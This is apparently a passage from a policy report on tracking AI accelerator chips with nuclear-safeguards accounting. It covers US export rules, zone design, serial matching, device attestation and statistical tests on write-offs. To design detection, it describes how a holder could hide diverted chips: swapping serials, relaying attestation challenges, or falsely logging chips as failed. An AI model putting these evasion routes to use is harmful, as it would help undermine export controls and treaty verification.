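A simpler alternative is a register of chip owners that records sales but not moves between an owner's buildings. This would show whom to ask about a chip. But inspectors take inventories of places, so the register would also need to record locations before anyone could use it to close a balance.

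### Which duties are law

No law described here creates a full chip account, but US export controls now require some of the entries. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule to stop restricted buyers from using American chips through data centres in third countries (BIS, 2026). Since the rule came into force on 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. Monthly reports can replace the licence if the buyer or its ultimate parent company has its headquarters in the United States.

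National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) lists what these reports must contain: the parties and their parent companies, the destination, the product, its computing performance, the quantity and the date. The list does not include serial numbers, so the reports record one flow, from exporters to buyers in five countries, by product and quantity. They contain no opening or closing inventory, so nobody can use them alone to calculate how many chips are missing.

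Foundries and packaging firms have different duties. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) set out checks to help them comply with export controls, and the 2026 rule made it harder for some of their customers' chips to avoid the strictest classification. These checks cover who designed a chip and what it can do, and they control what may leave the factory. They don't reconcile the number of dies made with the number shipped.

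Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that, by early December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to put the Chip Security Act into the annual defence bill, which Congress had yet to pass. The act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad.

*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version of the bill that a House committee passed in March, which counts "periodic on-site audits or inventories" as one of several acceptable mechanisms. The Commerce Department would have up to a year to impose the requirement. Rehman, who claims no legal experience, objects that owners could move chips before a predictable audit. The objection is sound, but "periodic" doesn't prevent the department from choosing random dates.

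According to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, Nvidia will require foreign companies that specialise in renting out AI chips to run its Fleet Intelligence software, which already covers more than 100,000 processors. Nvidia could then verify the chips' identities and locations during BIS inspections, and it also plans physical checks after delivery. This is the closest of these measures to an inventory by serial number, but it is company policy, and Nvidia has not disclosed any penalty for refusing.

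Malaysia may add a national record of chip flows. *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reports that, according to Malaysia's trade minister, data centres will have to disclose their AI processor imports and their power use. A Malaysian authority could record the imports as increases in its chip balance and use the power figures to help judge whether a data centre runs as many chips as it declares.

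### Large zones and small zones

Suppose a company has 100,000 AI chips at ten sites and moves 20,000 of them between sites each year. If the whole company is one zone, it reports none of these moves. It could send 1,000 chips to a site that does forbidden work, and its balance would still be zero because the chips never left the zone.

If each site is a zone, every move needs an entry at both ends, which makes 40,000 entries a year. At an illustrative error rate of one in 200, about 200 entries would be wrong each year, or 50 each quarter. That is nearly half of the 112 missing H100s that a quarterly count would have to detect under the draft treaty's limit. If each rack of 72 accelerators were a zone, repairs and rearrangements might raise the number of moves to 100,000 a year. The company would then make 250 errors a quarter, more than twice that 112-chip threshold. Serial numbers would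 help staff trace many of these errors, but someone would have to investigate each one.

Making each site a zone therefore seems best for large owners. Racks can serve as inventory points, so the closing list gives each chip's rack but the operator doesn't report each move between racks. Baker suggests that inspectors watch the exits of rooms they haven't yet checked, to keep chips from being moved ahead of a count.

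Small zones also make it easier to overlook a theft that spans several of them, because the shortfall at each site may look like poor record-keeping. The authority therefore still needs a total for all zones. The new US rule adds up computing power in a similar way. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule treats data centres in different places as linked if they share resources and workloads over a network.

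### Old chips and countries outside the account

An account opened today has to start with chips that manufacturers sold years ago. Under a nuclear safeguards agreement, a state sends the IAEA a list of all the material it has to declare. The list is due within 30 days of the end of the month in which the agreement takes effect. If an owner leaves a chip off the equivalent list for chips, that chip never enters the book inventory, and no later balance will show it as missing.

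An authority could check the opening list against past production. If manufacturers had sold five million accelerators, and owners declared 4.6 million and documented the scrapping of 250,000, then 150,000 would be unaccounted for. That is only 3% of the total, but more than a thousand times the 130 H100s needed for the 90-day run. Even with a very accurate account of new chips, the authority would know little about what a state could do with this hidden stock.

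Scher and colleagues would look for such chips with intelligence work, power-consumption data, whistleblowers and inspections of suspected sites. The IAEA advises national authorities to collect as many records as possible from before the agreement. The account should also let owners add a forgotten server later without automatic punishment, which would give them a reason to keep it hidden. Nuclear accountants can record material that returns to the account as an "accidental gain".

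Exports to a country outside the account create another gap. Nuclear accountants can remove exported material from a state's books when the receiving state takes responsibility for it. If nobody in the receiving country keeps a chip account, the exporting authority should move the chips to a separate list of unverified exports instead of counting them as properly transferred. Scher and colleagues would go further and deny chips and chip-making supplies to countries that stay out.

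US law deals with part of the problem. According to National Law Review, a foreign-made chip subject to US export controls stays subject to them after a manufacturer builds it into a foreign board or server. The US therefore keeps its legal claim when the unit changes, but somebody still has to find the server. If an outside country makes its own accelerators, they never cross a boundary of the account.

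### When use moves and the chip does not

A company in one country can rent accelerators in another and train a model on them over the internet. The chips stay in their racks and every serial number matches, so the account shows none missing. This is a serious gap for a treaty that limits training or an export control aimed at particular users.

The new US rule controls access to computing power through the hardware supplier. An exporter needs a licence if it knows the chips will go to a data centre that gives companies based in China or certain other restricted countries access to more computing power than about 750 H100s provide. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes that the rule also covers indirect access, as when a customer elsewhere trains a model for a Chinese user. A data centre needs a new authorisation if it later starts providing such access with chips it already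 has. Similarly, a nuclear operator has to report a change in the category of its uranium even when the uranium stays where it is.

BIS controls shipments and later transfers of chips. Congress was also considering a bill to give the Commerce Department authority over remote access to them, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

A chip account could record rentals in a second balance, measured in chip-hours. A data centre with 10,000 accelerators has 7.2 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. If its operator reports 6,000,000 hours rented to named customers, 628,000 used by its own staff, and 500,000 idle or under repair, then 72,000 chip-hours, or 1%, are unexplained. This equals 3,000 chip-days, about a quarter of the computation in a run at the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations, assuming the chips are H100s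 running at 50% utilisation.

Unlike the count of serial numbers, this balance would seldom be exactly zero, because operators would have to estimate some idle time and divide the use of shared machines among customers. It would also depend on knowing who the customers are. Someone who rents 3,000 chip-days from each of four data centres under four names could complete the run without leaving a gap in any data centre's balance.

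## What replaces measurement error when chips have serial numbers

Shoman notes that counting is the only kind of measurement that can be completely accurate. If every accelerator has its own serial number, sigma-MUF is therefore zero, and one missing chip is an anomaly, as one missing fuel assembly is at a reactor. But a chip can also seem to be missing because somebody made a mistake in the list. Operators of nuclear item areas have decades of experience with such mistakes.

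### How inspectors check fuel under water

Spent fuel assemblies sit in racks at the bottom of a deep pool of water, which cools them and shields people from their radiation. *Maintaining Continuity of Knowledge of Spent Fuel Pools* (Benz, Tanner and colleagues, 2016) describes how the IAEA verifies them. At a physical inventory, inspectors check the whole pool for gross defects. They can count the assemblies by their Cerenkov light, the faint glow that the fuel's radiation produces in water. With a digital viewing device, the check takes a few seconds and nobody has to move the fuel, according to *The International Atomic Energy Agency's Experience Verifying Spent Fuel* (Orton, Parise and colleagues, 2017). The pattern of light also helps inspectors tell a real assembly from a dummy.

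This check doesn't identify the individual assembly. To do that, inspectors have to use an underwater camera to read the serial number engraved on the assembly's handle. They typically do this only for fuel in the reactor core and during transfers. Between visits they rely on cameras pointed at the pool and on seals at gates and exits. If the lights fail and the pool isn't visible on camera, inspectors may have to measure a random sample of assemblies again and reread their serial numbers.

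A chip account could divide the work in the same way. Inspectors would read chips' identities carefully when they enter a site, later check quickly that they are still there, and seal stores of spare or retired chips that nobody needs to touch. Seals would be less useful on running servers, which technicians have to open for repairs.

### Balances that were zero only on paper

Identity checks have been weak at some American nuclear power plants. GAO's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2005), an audit by the investigative arm of Congress, found that the rules required a physical inventory every year but didn't define the term. Some plants checked the serial number of every fuel assembly. One counted pieces without reading the numbers, another checked only the items that had moved since the last inventory, and a third only reviewed the paperwork.

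The missing items were usually single fuel rods or fragments that staff had taken out of their assemblies. At the Millstone plant in Connecticut, staff put two damaged rods in a separate container in the 1970s. The rods appear in records from 1979 and 1980 but not on later maps of the pool. Nobody noticed until November 2000. The operator never found the rods and concluded that it had probably shipped them to a waste site in South Carolina by mistake. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) fined the operator $288,000.

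Millstone's reports to the NRC had never shown the rods leaving, so the official account stayed in balance for about twenty years. *Spent Fuel Missing from Millstone Unit 1* (Travers, 2001) explains why the NRC's own inspections would probably have missed the error too. The procedure called for a spot check of ten assemblies and didn't mention loose rods. In a hypothetical pool of 2,000 assemblies with 60 rods each, even an inspector who drew ten individual rods at random would have had about a one in 6,000 chance of picking either of the two loose ones.

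A separate class for loose rods would have helped only while the rods were still on the list. After 1980, the error could be found by comparing the new pool map with the old one and asking for the shipping record of every item missing from the new one. For chips, too, the accountant should start from the previous list of serial numbers, add arrivals and remove departures one by one, and never accept a fresh list as a replacement.

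In other cases the records contradicted each other or gave the wrong place:

| Place | Discrepancy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Vermont Yankee, 2004 | Two rod pieces were not in their recorded container | The operator found them in the same pool after three months, at a cost of several million dollars |
| Humboldt Bay, California, 2004 | One record put three rod segments in the pool in 1968; another had them leaving with their assembly in 1969 | The search was still going on in 2005 |
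| Jülich, Germany, 2011 | Officials could not say where 2,285 fuel balls were | Within days, the research centre said they had never left |

Replying to the audit on the NRC's behalf, McGaffigan (2005) stresses that the American errors were decades old when they were discovered. The reply also dates the cutting of the Humboldt Bay rod to the mid-1970s in one paragraph and to the 1960s in another. The checkers' databases can be wrong too. In 1991 NRC staff mistakenly changed the total for some old Millstone shipments from 36 kg to 43 kg, and the mistake came to light only when a Millstone representative asked about it ten years later.

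The Jülich case was mainly a failure to track where the fuel balls were. UPI (2011) reported that the state government had told a local politician it didn't know where they were. The federal radiation protection office (BfS) found no sign of them in the records of the Asse mine, a waste repository (*On the article "Ball-shaped fuel elements from Jülich Research Center missing"*, 2011).

None of these cases proves theft, and the amounts at the American plants were small. Travers estimates that the two Millstone rods held about 40 g of plutonium, or 0.5% of a significant quantity. An item account can raise an alarm for a loss far below its goal quantity. This sensitivity is useful if the operator can explain an alarm in a day, but it becomes a burden if the explanation takes three months and costs several million dollars.

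A case from Libya shows why a count alone can't settle such an alarm. In March 2023, after a postponed inspection, the IAEA found that ten declared drums with about 2.5 tonnes of natural uranium were not at their site, according to Inquirer's *Tons of uranium missing from Libyan site, IAEA tells member states*. Nuclear Engineering International describes a later video of workers counting 18 barrels, but the count couldn't show whether these were the declared drums or what was in them. Inspectors went to check, confirmed that the drums they found contained uranium and watched workers return them to the store, as China Daily (2023) reported. Even then, a relatively small amount was still missing. Libya Security Monitor's *IAEA inspectors locate most of the missing uranium in southern Libya* (2023) says that the IAEA was still comparing the quantities with those it had verified earlier.

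### What can go wrong in a list of chips

Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, proposes a chip equivalent of the nuclear inventory list. Data centres would confidentially report all their hardware, including chips, motherboards, memory, network equipment and cooling systems. She rates its feasibility as low for now because no central body exists that could demand the reports. Listing the other hardware would help inspectors cross-check the chip count. For example, they would have reason to investigate a hall with more motherboards than its listed chips need.

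The following model of errors in such a list is inferred from nuclear and ordinary inventory practice. "Systematic" here means that the same cause repeatedly produces the same error.

| Error | Effect on the total | Random or systematic | Does it cancel over time? | Check that exposes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival not entered | Apparent gain | Either | No | Pick a chip in a rack and look for it in the list |
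| Departure not entered | Apparent loss | Either | No | Pick a chip in the list and look for it in the rack |
| Chip entered twice | Apparent loss | Random, or systematic if software imports a file twice | No | Search for repeated serials |
| Entry made late | Loss or gain | Often systematic | Yes, in the next period | Compare shipping dates with entry dates |
| Wrong model | None, but computing power is wrong | Often systematic | No | Read the model from the chip |
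| Wrong location | Loss at one site, gain at another | Usually random | Only in the company's total | Search the lists of all sites |
| Replacement board not entered | None | Systematic | No, it accumulates | Match serials; check repair records |
| Identity copied to another chip | None if the copy fills the original's place | Deliberate | No | Test both chips at the same time |
| Identity altered, or attached to a different chip | None | Deliberate | No | Compare the label with the identity inside |

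A late entry creates a discrepancy that cancels in the next period, like an error in a plutonium inventory that closes one balance and opens the next. Most other errors stay in the books until somebody corrects them.

Inspectors need to sample from both the list and the racks. Sampling from the list, the method described earlier for finding missing items, can't reveal a chip that nobody entered. Inspectors can find such a chip by picking chips in the racks and looking them up on the list, but only at sites they visit.

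Several rules in the IAEA glossary would prevent errors in chip accounts or make them easier to trace. Two batches in the same balance area can't have the same identifier at the same time. A correction must name the entry it corrects, so nobody can change an earlier entry unnoticed. An operator who renames a batch reports a decrease under the old name and a matching increase under the new one, which would also be a good way to record a replaced board. Nuclear records also show whether staff measured a batch on site or copied the figure from an earlier measurement. A chip record could likewise show whether staff read the identifier from the chip or copied it from the supplier's delivery note.

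### How common such errors are

Error rates from other inventories vary widely because people define an error differently. *Inventory Record Inaccuracy* (DeHoratius and Raman, 2008) compared nearly 370,000 inventory records with the stock in 37 shops of one retailer and found 65% of them inaccurate. Each record gave the quantity of one product, so a single misplaced unit made it wrong. If each record covered ten units and each unit had a 10% chance of causing an error, about 65% of the records would be wrong. A list of expensive chips with individual serials should be much more accurate than a shop's records, but we can't infer how much more from the 65% figure.

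Military equipment is a closer comparison, because the owner tracks sensitive weapons by serial number. *Evaluation of the DoD's Enhanced End-Use Monitoring of Defense Articles Provided to Ukraine* (US Defense Department Inspector General, 2024) found that in June 2023 serial-number inventories were overdue for 59% of such weapons by value, about $1.0 billion out of $1.7 billion. An overdue inventory doesn't mean that a weapon is missing, but this wartime example shows that an account can be out of date even when every item has a good identifier.

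For chips, the number of wrong entries matters less than how many chips each one covers. The company in the previous section, with 100,000 chips and ten sites, had 50 chips recorded wrongly each quarter. If the errors are independent and equally likely to produce an apparent gain or loss, and n errors of c chips each are expected, the standard deviation of their total is c√n.

| Chips covered by one entry | Expected wrong entries per quarter | Standard deviation of the total |
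|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 7 chips |
| 8 (a server) | 6.25 | 20 chips |
| 400 (a delivery) | 0.125 | 141 chips |

The average number of chips in error is 50 in every row. When each entry covers a whole delivery, most quarters have no error, but about one in eight has a gap of 400 chips or more. A gap that large can usually be traced directly to one missing document.

If staff record chips in servers of eight, a 5% test on the total would have a threshold of about 33 chips. It would almost certainly detect the loss of 112, the number that mattered for a quarterly count under the draft treaty, so the total is a useful first check. But inspectors shouldn't treat the 33 chips as an allowance for error, as they would with plutonium, because somebody can still look up where a particular chip went, while a weighing error in last year's powder can no longer be traced. An inspector who ignored every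 gap below 33 would needlessly let a thief take nearly 33 chips each quarter.

### Matching serial by serial

A thief can also keep the total at zero by putting something else in the empty slot. For example, the list might have ten accelerators and the inspector might find ten.

| Slot | Serial in the list | Serial found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | C01 | C01 |
| 2 | C02 | C02 |
| 3 | C03 | C05 |
| 4 | C04 | C11 |
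| 5 | C05 | C03 |
| 6 | C06 | C06 |
| 7 | C07 | C07 |
| 8 | C08 | C12 |
| 9 | C09 | C09 |
| 10 | C10 | C10 |

The totals agree, so a balance that only counts units shows nothing wrong. Matching the serial numbers shows that C04 and C08 are missing and that C11 and C12 are unexpected. C03 and C05 have only changed places.

The inspector now has four serials to ask about. The manufacturer's repair records show that C11 replaced C04, which explains two of them. Staff moved C12 from another site without recording it, so that site's list still contains it. Nothing in the records explains why C08 is missing. It may have been lying in a repair cupboard for months, or somebody may have sold it.

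In general,

gap in the total = missing serials − unexpected serials

The net difference here is 2 − 2 = 0. Adding the two numbers instead gives four, the number of discrepancies that somebody has to explain. The lists still show opposite errors that cancel in the net difference.

The difference grows when an error is systematic. If a company replaces 1,000 boards a year and never enters the new serials, its total stays correct, but after a year 1,000 listed chips are absent and 1,000 unlisted ones are present. A thief who swapped 112 chips for unlisted older ones would raise each figure only to 1,112. The company would have to correct its repair entries before inspectors could use the list to detect the theft.

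Typing mistakes also produce pairs of one missing serial and one unexpected serial. If staff recording serials by hand get one in 1,000 wrong, a full count of 100,000 chips yields about 100 false missing serials and usually as many false unexpected ones. Scanners, and check digits that make most mistyped numbers invalid, would catch most of these mistakes. A computer can match the lists in seconds, so nearly all the work is in reading the chips and explaining the mismatches.

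### Tying the record to the chip

Matching works only if the serial belongs to the chip in front of the inspector. A printed serial is the simplest way to link a chip to its record, and anyone can read it, even when the power is off. But somebody can copy the label or move it to another board. Printed serials are therefore good evidence in an honest company's annual count, but weak evidence if the owner wants to deceive the inspector.

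A device key is harder to copy. The manufacturer stores this secret number inside the chip and keeps a matching public number. The inspector sends a new random message, the chip signs it with the secret number, and the inspector checks the signature against the public number. A recording of an earlier answer is useless because the message changes each time. In attestation, the chip also signs a report on the software that controls it.

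Data-centre accelerators such as Nvidia's H100 already have such keys, which cloud customers use to check that they are dealing with a genuine chip in a secure state. Baker and colleagues describe some versions of these security features as commonplace. But they think states could probably circumvent verification that relies on these features until researchers solve several problems, including how to check that a finished chip matches its published design and how to protect it against tampering. Some existing chips might be too insecure to use and need replacing. Baker and colleagues are mostly concerned with verifying what a chip computes, which is harder than verifying which chip it is, but both depend on the key staying secret and on the manufacturer not issuing the same identity twice.

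A correct signature shows that the key was used, but not where it is. An owner might forward the inspectors' challenge to a chip in another building. Inspectors could make this harder by choosing the server themselves, connecting directly to it and cutting its outside connections during the test. If they suspected a key had been copied, they could challenge the two chips thought to hold it at the same moment. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software suggests that collecting chip identities over a network is practical on a large scale, but this doesn't show that it would work with an uncooperative owner.

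Physical fingerprints rely on tiny differences from manufacturing. Some are electrical, such as the values that memory cells tend to take at power-on, which makers of security chips already use to generate keys. Others are visible under magnification, such as the texture of a package or circuit board. Nobody appears to have published a test of either kind on a large inventory of AI accelerators. Someone would also have to record each chip's fingerprint before it left the factory, so the method would not cover the millions already sold.

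Unlike a serial number, a fingerprint has to be measured, so it brings measurement error back into the account. If a scanner wrongly rejected one genuine chip in 1,000, a full count of 100,000 would give about 100 false alarms, close to the 112 missing chips inspectors are looking for. Scanning the rejected chips again would reduce the false alarms to about 0.1 if the errors were random. But if heat had changed the surface of a chip's package, the chip would fail the second scan for the same reason it failed the first.

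A sensible check would therefore use labels for the full count, keys for a random sample or for every running chip, and fingerprints for disputed cases once the technique is ready. A dead chip can't sign a message, though, so inspectors may have to rely on the labels alone when an owner hands over burnt-out accelerators.

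## Telling diversion from failure and scrapping

A holder who has secretly sold an accelerator can hide the sale by recording that the chip burnt out and went to a recycler, without forging a serial number. The entry removes the chip from the list, so the inspector finds nothing missing when he compares the list with the racks. The inspector then has to judge whether the holder's write-offs are believable.

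### Nuclear losses that are hard to check

Nuclear accounts contain similar entries. The IAEA gives separate codes to decay, accidental loss and "measured discards", meaning material that an operator has measured or estimated and then disposed of in a way that rules out further nuclear use.

Decay is the easiest to check. The half-life of plutonium-241 is the same in every plant, so an inspector can calculate the loss independently. Discards are harder to check because waste is difficult to measure. The IAEA expects an uncertainty of 25% in closing the balance of a separate waste store, compared with 1% at a plutonium reprocessing plant. If a waste store held 32 kg of plutonium (an illustrative figure), its σ would be 8 kg, or one significant quantity. An accidental loss may leave nothing to measure, so the operator has to record how he investigated its cause and size.

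Chip failure resembles radioactive decay in that nobody can predict which chip will fail next, but a large stock loses a roughly predictable share each year. Unlike a half-life, that share differs between data centres and changes over time. A failed chip also resembles discarded nuclear material, because an inspector can't examine it again once a recycler has shredded it.

### Faults and write-offs

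Published failure rates mostly count interruptions to work, not chips that died. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) covers a cluster of 504 Nvidia B200 accelerators over 55 days. The chips' driver software reported ten GPU failures, equivalent to about 13% of the chips per year, but the standard remedy was a GPU reset for six, a reboot for two and a job restart for the other two. For a 54-day training run on 16,384 chips at Meta, Lockwood counts 148 interruptions from faulty GPUs and 72 from their memory, together equivalent to about 9% of the chips per year.

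There is no fixed ratio of write-offs to faults. *Leto* (2026) reports that restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7% of failures in 19 large training jobs at ByteDance, while the share was 73% in a study of a 256-GPU system. Even a fault that needs a technician may have nothing to do with the accelerator. *HardwareDx* (Wen, Markowitz and colleagues, 2026) reports that a machine in Google's data centres has more than 100 replaceable parts, and that unplugging one part and plugging it back in fixes many failures.

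Operators usually write off a GPU after repeated faults. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) reports that staff on the Delta supercomputer in Illinois replace GPUs that repeatedly fail to swap a bad row of memory for a spare one. An inspector therefore needs a reference rate for permanent removals, but nobody seems to publish one for current AI accelerators.

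### Testing a year's write-offs

The following test is inferred from the nuclear methods, and its numbers are illustrative. Suppose that N chips are in use all year and that each has a probability p of failing for good. The expected number of write-offs is Np. If the chips fail independently and the reference rate p has a standard error of u, then

variance of the excess = N·p·(1 − p) + N²·u²

The first term comes from chance. The second comes from not knowing the true rate, and it behaves like a systematic measurement error because a mistake in the rate affects every chip in the same direction.

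With a million chips and a write-off rate of 5%, the inspector expects 50,000 write-offs, with a standard deviation of about 220 from chance alone. If he knew the rate exactly, he could detect an excess of about 720 with 95% probability at a 5% false-alarm rate. If the rate is uncertain by half a percentage point, the standard deviation rises to about 5,000. The alarm threshold is then about 58,200 write-offs, and the excess must reach about 16,500 chips to trigger the alarm 95% of the time.

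| Chips in stock | Expected write-offs | Spread from chance | Spread from the uncertain rate | Excess detected 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 | 7 | 5 | 28 |
| 10,000 | 500 | 22 | 50 | 180 |
| 100,000 | 5,000 | 69 | 500 | 1,660 |
| 1,000,000 | 50,000 | 218 | 5,000 | 16,500 |

For small holders the two sources of error are about equal, but for large ones uncertainty about the rate causes nearly all of the spread.

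The goal quantity of 130 H100s, based on the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, is far below the last figure in the table. If somebody took 130 chips from the stock of a million and reported them as burnt out, the test would raise an alarm 5.3% of the time, compared with 5% if nobody had taken any. The test could reliably detect the diversion of 130 chips only at holders with fewer than about 7,000.

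### A CUSUM test on monthly counts

The annual test also gives its answer late. Page's test can work on monthly write-offs instead. The inspector calculates the score S as before, but the reference value k now depends on how many write-offs he expects that month:

kₜ = Eₜ × (ρ − 1) / ln ρ

Here Eₜ is the expected number of write-offs in month t, and ρ is the multiple of the expected rate that the inspector wants to detect, so ρ = 1.5 means 50% more than expected. The formula for kₜ comes from the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare, independent events. A count of x changes the log-likelihood ratio of the higher rate to the normal one by x·ln ρ − Eₜ(ρ − 1), and dividing this by ln ρ gives x − kₜ. A binomial version would use the exact number of chips at risk, but the results are almost the same when only 0.4% of them fail in a month.

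Suppose a company has 2,400 accelerators and normally writes off 5% of them a year, or ten a month. To detect a 50% increase, the inspector uses k = 5/ln 1.5 ≈ 12.3. With an alarm threshold of 14, the chance of a false alarm in a year is below 5%. Starting in the fourth month, an employee steals about five chips a month and records them as failed.

| Month | Write-offs | Previous S + write-offs − 12.3 | New S |
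|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | −3.3 | 0 |
| 2 | 12 | −0.3 | 0 |
| 3 | 8 | −4.3 | 0 |
| 4 | 15 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 5 | 16 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| 6 | 14 | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| 7 | 17 | 12.8 | 12.8 |
| 8 | 16 | 16.5 | 16.5, alarm |

A test that checks each month separately, with a similar yearly false-alarm probability, would need 20 write-offs in one month to raise an alarm, so it would have missed this theft. Page's test detects it after five months, when about 25 chips are gone.

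The inspector recalculates Eₜ each month, so the stock does not have to stay constant. But he must not base Eₜ only on the company's history, which may already include thefts.

### Why honest write-offs vary

Both tests assume that the chips fail independently at a known rate. That assumption did not hold for Titan, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, with 18,688 Nvidia GPUs. Zimmer, Maxwell and colleagues report in *GPU Age-Aware Scheduling to Improve the Reliability of Leadership Jobs on Titan* that it started in 2013 with about one failure a week. Failures began to increase in July 2015, and at the peak Titan lost an average of 12 nodes a day, each with one GPU. By July 2017 the laboratory had replaced 9,500 GPUs. An inspector using the failure rate from the first two years would have suspected a large theft, but the cause was a manufacturing defect brought out by heat and age.

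Failures can also cluster on a smaller scale. If a fault always destroyed a whole server of eight accelerators, the spread in the previous example would rise from about three chips a month to nine, and the inspector should count incidents rather than chips. Some machines are also less reliable than others. In the B200 cluster that Lablup studied, three of the 63 machines accounted for more than half of the times staff left a machine out of a job, though some of these exclusions were only precautions. According to the *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025), machines that had failed before were more likely to fail again, even after repair.

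Failure rates can fall or rise with age. The same report says that fixing recurring faults cut a new cluster's daily failure rate from 2% to 0.1%, while Titan's GPUs became less reliable after a few years. The inspector should therefore calculate the expected write-offs separately for each model and age group and add them. Suppose that 600,000 newer chips fail at 3% a year and 400,000 older ones at 8%. The total is 50,000, or 5% of the stock. If a few years later 400,000 chips are newer and 600,000 are older, the total is 60,000. An inspector who still expected 5% of the stock to fail would raise a false alarm.

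Cooling and workload also affect failure rates. In *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer*, Ostrouchov, Maxwell and colleagues (2020) analysed more than 100,000 years of GPU operation and found that reliability depended strongly on the cooling design and on how the machine scheduled its jobs. Goedecke, in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, reads from their survival curves that even in the best-cooled cages, six-year survival ranged from over 90% to just over 60% depending on a GPU's position, which corresponds to average yearly losses of roughly 2% and 8%. An operator who moved chips from light use to constant training might also see more failures. The H100s on Delta were busy only about 20% of the time in their early months, so their failure record would be a poor guide to a data centre that runs them constantly.

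### Comparing similar operators

If a defect affects every chip of one model, all owners of that model should see more failures, so comparing owners removes part of the uncertainty about the failure rate. Suppose ten owners each have 100,000 chips of the same model and age, and their true failure rates have a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points. Comparing one owner with the average of the other nine would detect an excess of about 730 chips 95% of the time. With the uncertain reference rate, the excess would have to be 1,660 chips to be detected as often.

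Engineers already use this idea on individual chips. *From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares each GPU with others in the same machine that are doing the same task, because temperature and power readings depend heavily on the workload. Inspectors would likewise have to match operators by cooling and workload, since the differences within a single Titan cage were larger than 0.2 points a year. Comparing operators also doesn't help if a government tells all its operators to overstate their failures.

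Warranty claims would provide an outside check on the failures operators report, but they have been unstable. Notebookcheck, citing Warranty Week (2026), reports that Nvidia's claims cost $81 million in 2024 and $894 million in 2025. These totals are in dollars and include ordinary graphics cards, so they can't be converted directly into a number of failed accelerators.

Retirement is even harder to predict because the company decides when it happens. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) points out that a data centre with limited power may earn more by replacing working chips with newer ones that do more work per watt. A company could reasonably retire 100,000 working accelerators in one month. It should record these separately from failures, because a failure rate can't predict how many chips will be retired, and because retired chips that still work would be useful to a thief.

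### Asking for the remains

The inspector can avoid most of this statistical problem by requiring the holder to show him the dead chips. If 130 of 50,000 write-offs are false, the sampling formula for missing items gives a 95% chance that about 1,140 random checks will find at least one write-off for which the holder has no chip. For the test of write-off rates to have the same chance of detection, the excess would have to be 16,500 write-offs.

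Nuclear accounting classes material as "retained waste" if the operator can't recover it for now but keeps it in storage. The material leaves the inventory of the balance area but stays under safeguards, and the operator records a transfer back if it is recovered later. A dead accelerator could have the same status until an inspector has checked it. The holder could provide the evidence in several ways. No agency has tried these methods on a chip account, so the costs and effects described here are inferred from how accelerators are built and repaired.

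One way to check a reported failure is to return the unit to the manufacturer. Owners already depend on outside repair for some failures. *SIGMA* (2025), which describes a cluster of about 2,000 accelerators, reports that the supplier's servicing schedule was the main limit on how quickly machines returned to service. The manufacturer has the best equipment for reading the identity inside a damaged chip, and its records are separate from the holder's. But the holder pays for shipping, gives up any salvage value, and may object to sending away hardware that could reveal how he uses it. If the manufacturer repairs the chip and sends it to somebody else, the account should show a transfer, because the chip never left the usable stock.

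The inspector could also watch the holder destroy the chips. He must read each chip's identity first, because he can't check it afterwards. At one minute per chip, 50,000 chips would take 833 hours, or about five months of one inspector's working time, excluding travel. Storing dead chips and shredding them in batches would require fewer visits. Destroying a chip that is beyond repair costs the holder little, but a retired chip may still have resale value. The holder should be free to sell it to a buyer who enters it in their own account.

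A holder who wants to salvage parts can keep only the piece that carries the chip's identity and sell the heat sink, power components and chassis. At 100 cubic centimetres each, 50,000 processor packages would fill only five cubic metres. The holder would have to pay for removing the packages and for a sealed store, which would need protection against theft.

The piece he keeps must be the processor, not just a board with a serial number. Titan's defect was on the card, not in the GPU chip, so a dead card could still carry a working processor. A thief with the right equipment might move that processor to another board and hand in the original board as proof of failure. Diagnoses are also sometimes wrong. Wen and colleagues report that more than 95% of the components their system labels faulty are faulty. Even at that accuracy, 50,000 discarded accelerators could include up to 2,500 working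 ones, about 19 times the goal quantity.

A receipt from a disposal company is weaker evidence than any of these. *Reverse Supply Chains in Semiconductor / IC Industry*, a set of unsigned notes, lists such companies' services as including equipment resale, parts harvesting and recycling. A chip "sent for disposal" may therefore now be in use by somebody else. A refurbisher who builds one working accelerator from two broken ones should record the reused processor under its original identity.

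Computer logs can support a claim that a chip failed, but they can't substitute for the chip's physical remains. The warning system built by Sun and colleagues detected between a third and four-fifths of failures in advance, depending on the type. Many real failures would therefore leave no earlier warning for an inspector to find, and the owner also controls the logs.

Some chips will leave no remains, for example after a fire or a theft. The holder should report these as missing and explain each case, as a nuclear operator must for an accidental loss. Suppose such chips normally make up 1% of write-offs in the stock of a million, or 500 a year, with an uncertainty of 50. A test on these alone would have a 95% chance of detecting an excess of about 180 chips, which is close to the goal of 130.

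Chips scrapped before the account opened leave a bigger gap, because most of their remains no longer exist. In the earlier example of an opening inventory, owners said they had scrapped 250,000 of the five million accelerators ever sold. If inspectors expected 5% to have been scrapped, give or take half a percentage point, the spread would be 25,000 chips. Owners could then overstate past scrapping by 41,000 chips and still have an even chance of passing the test.

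## When sender and receiver disagree

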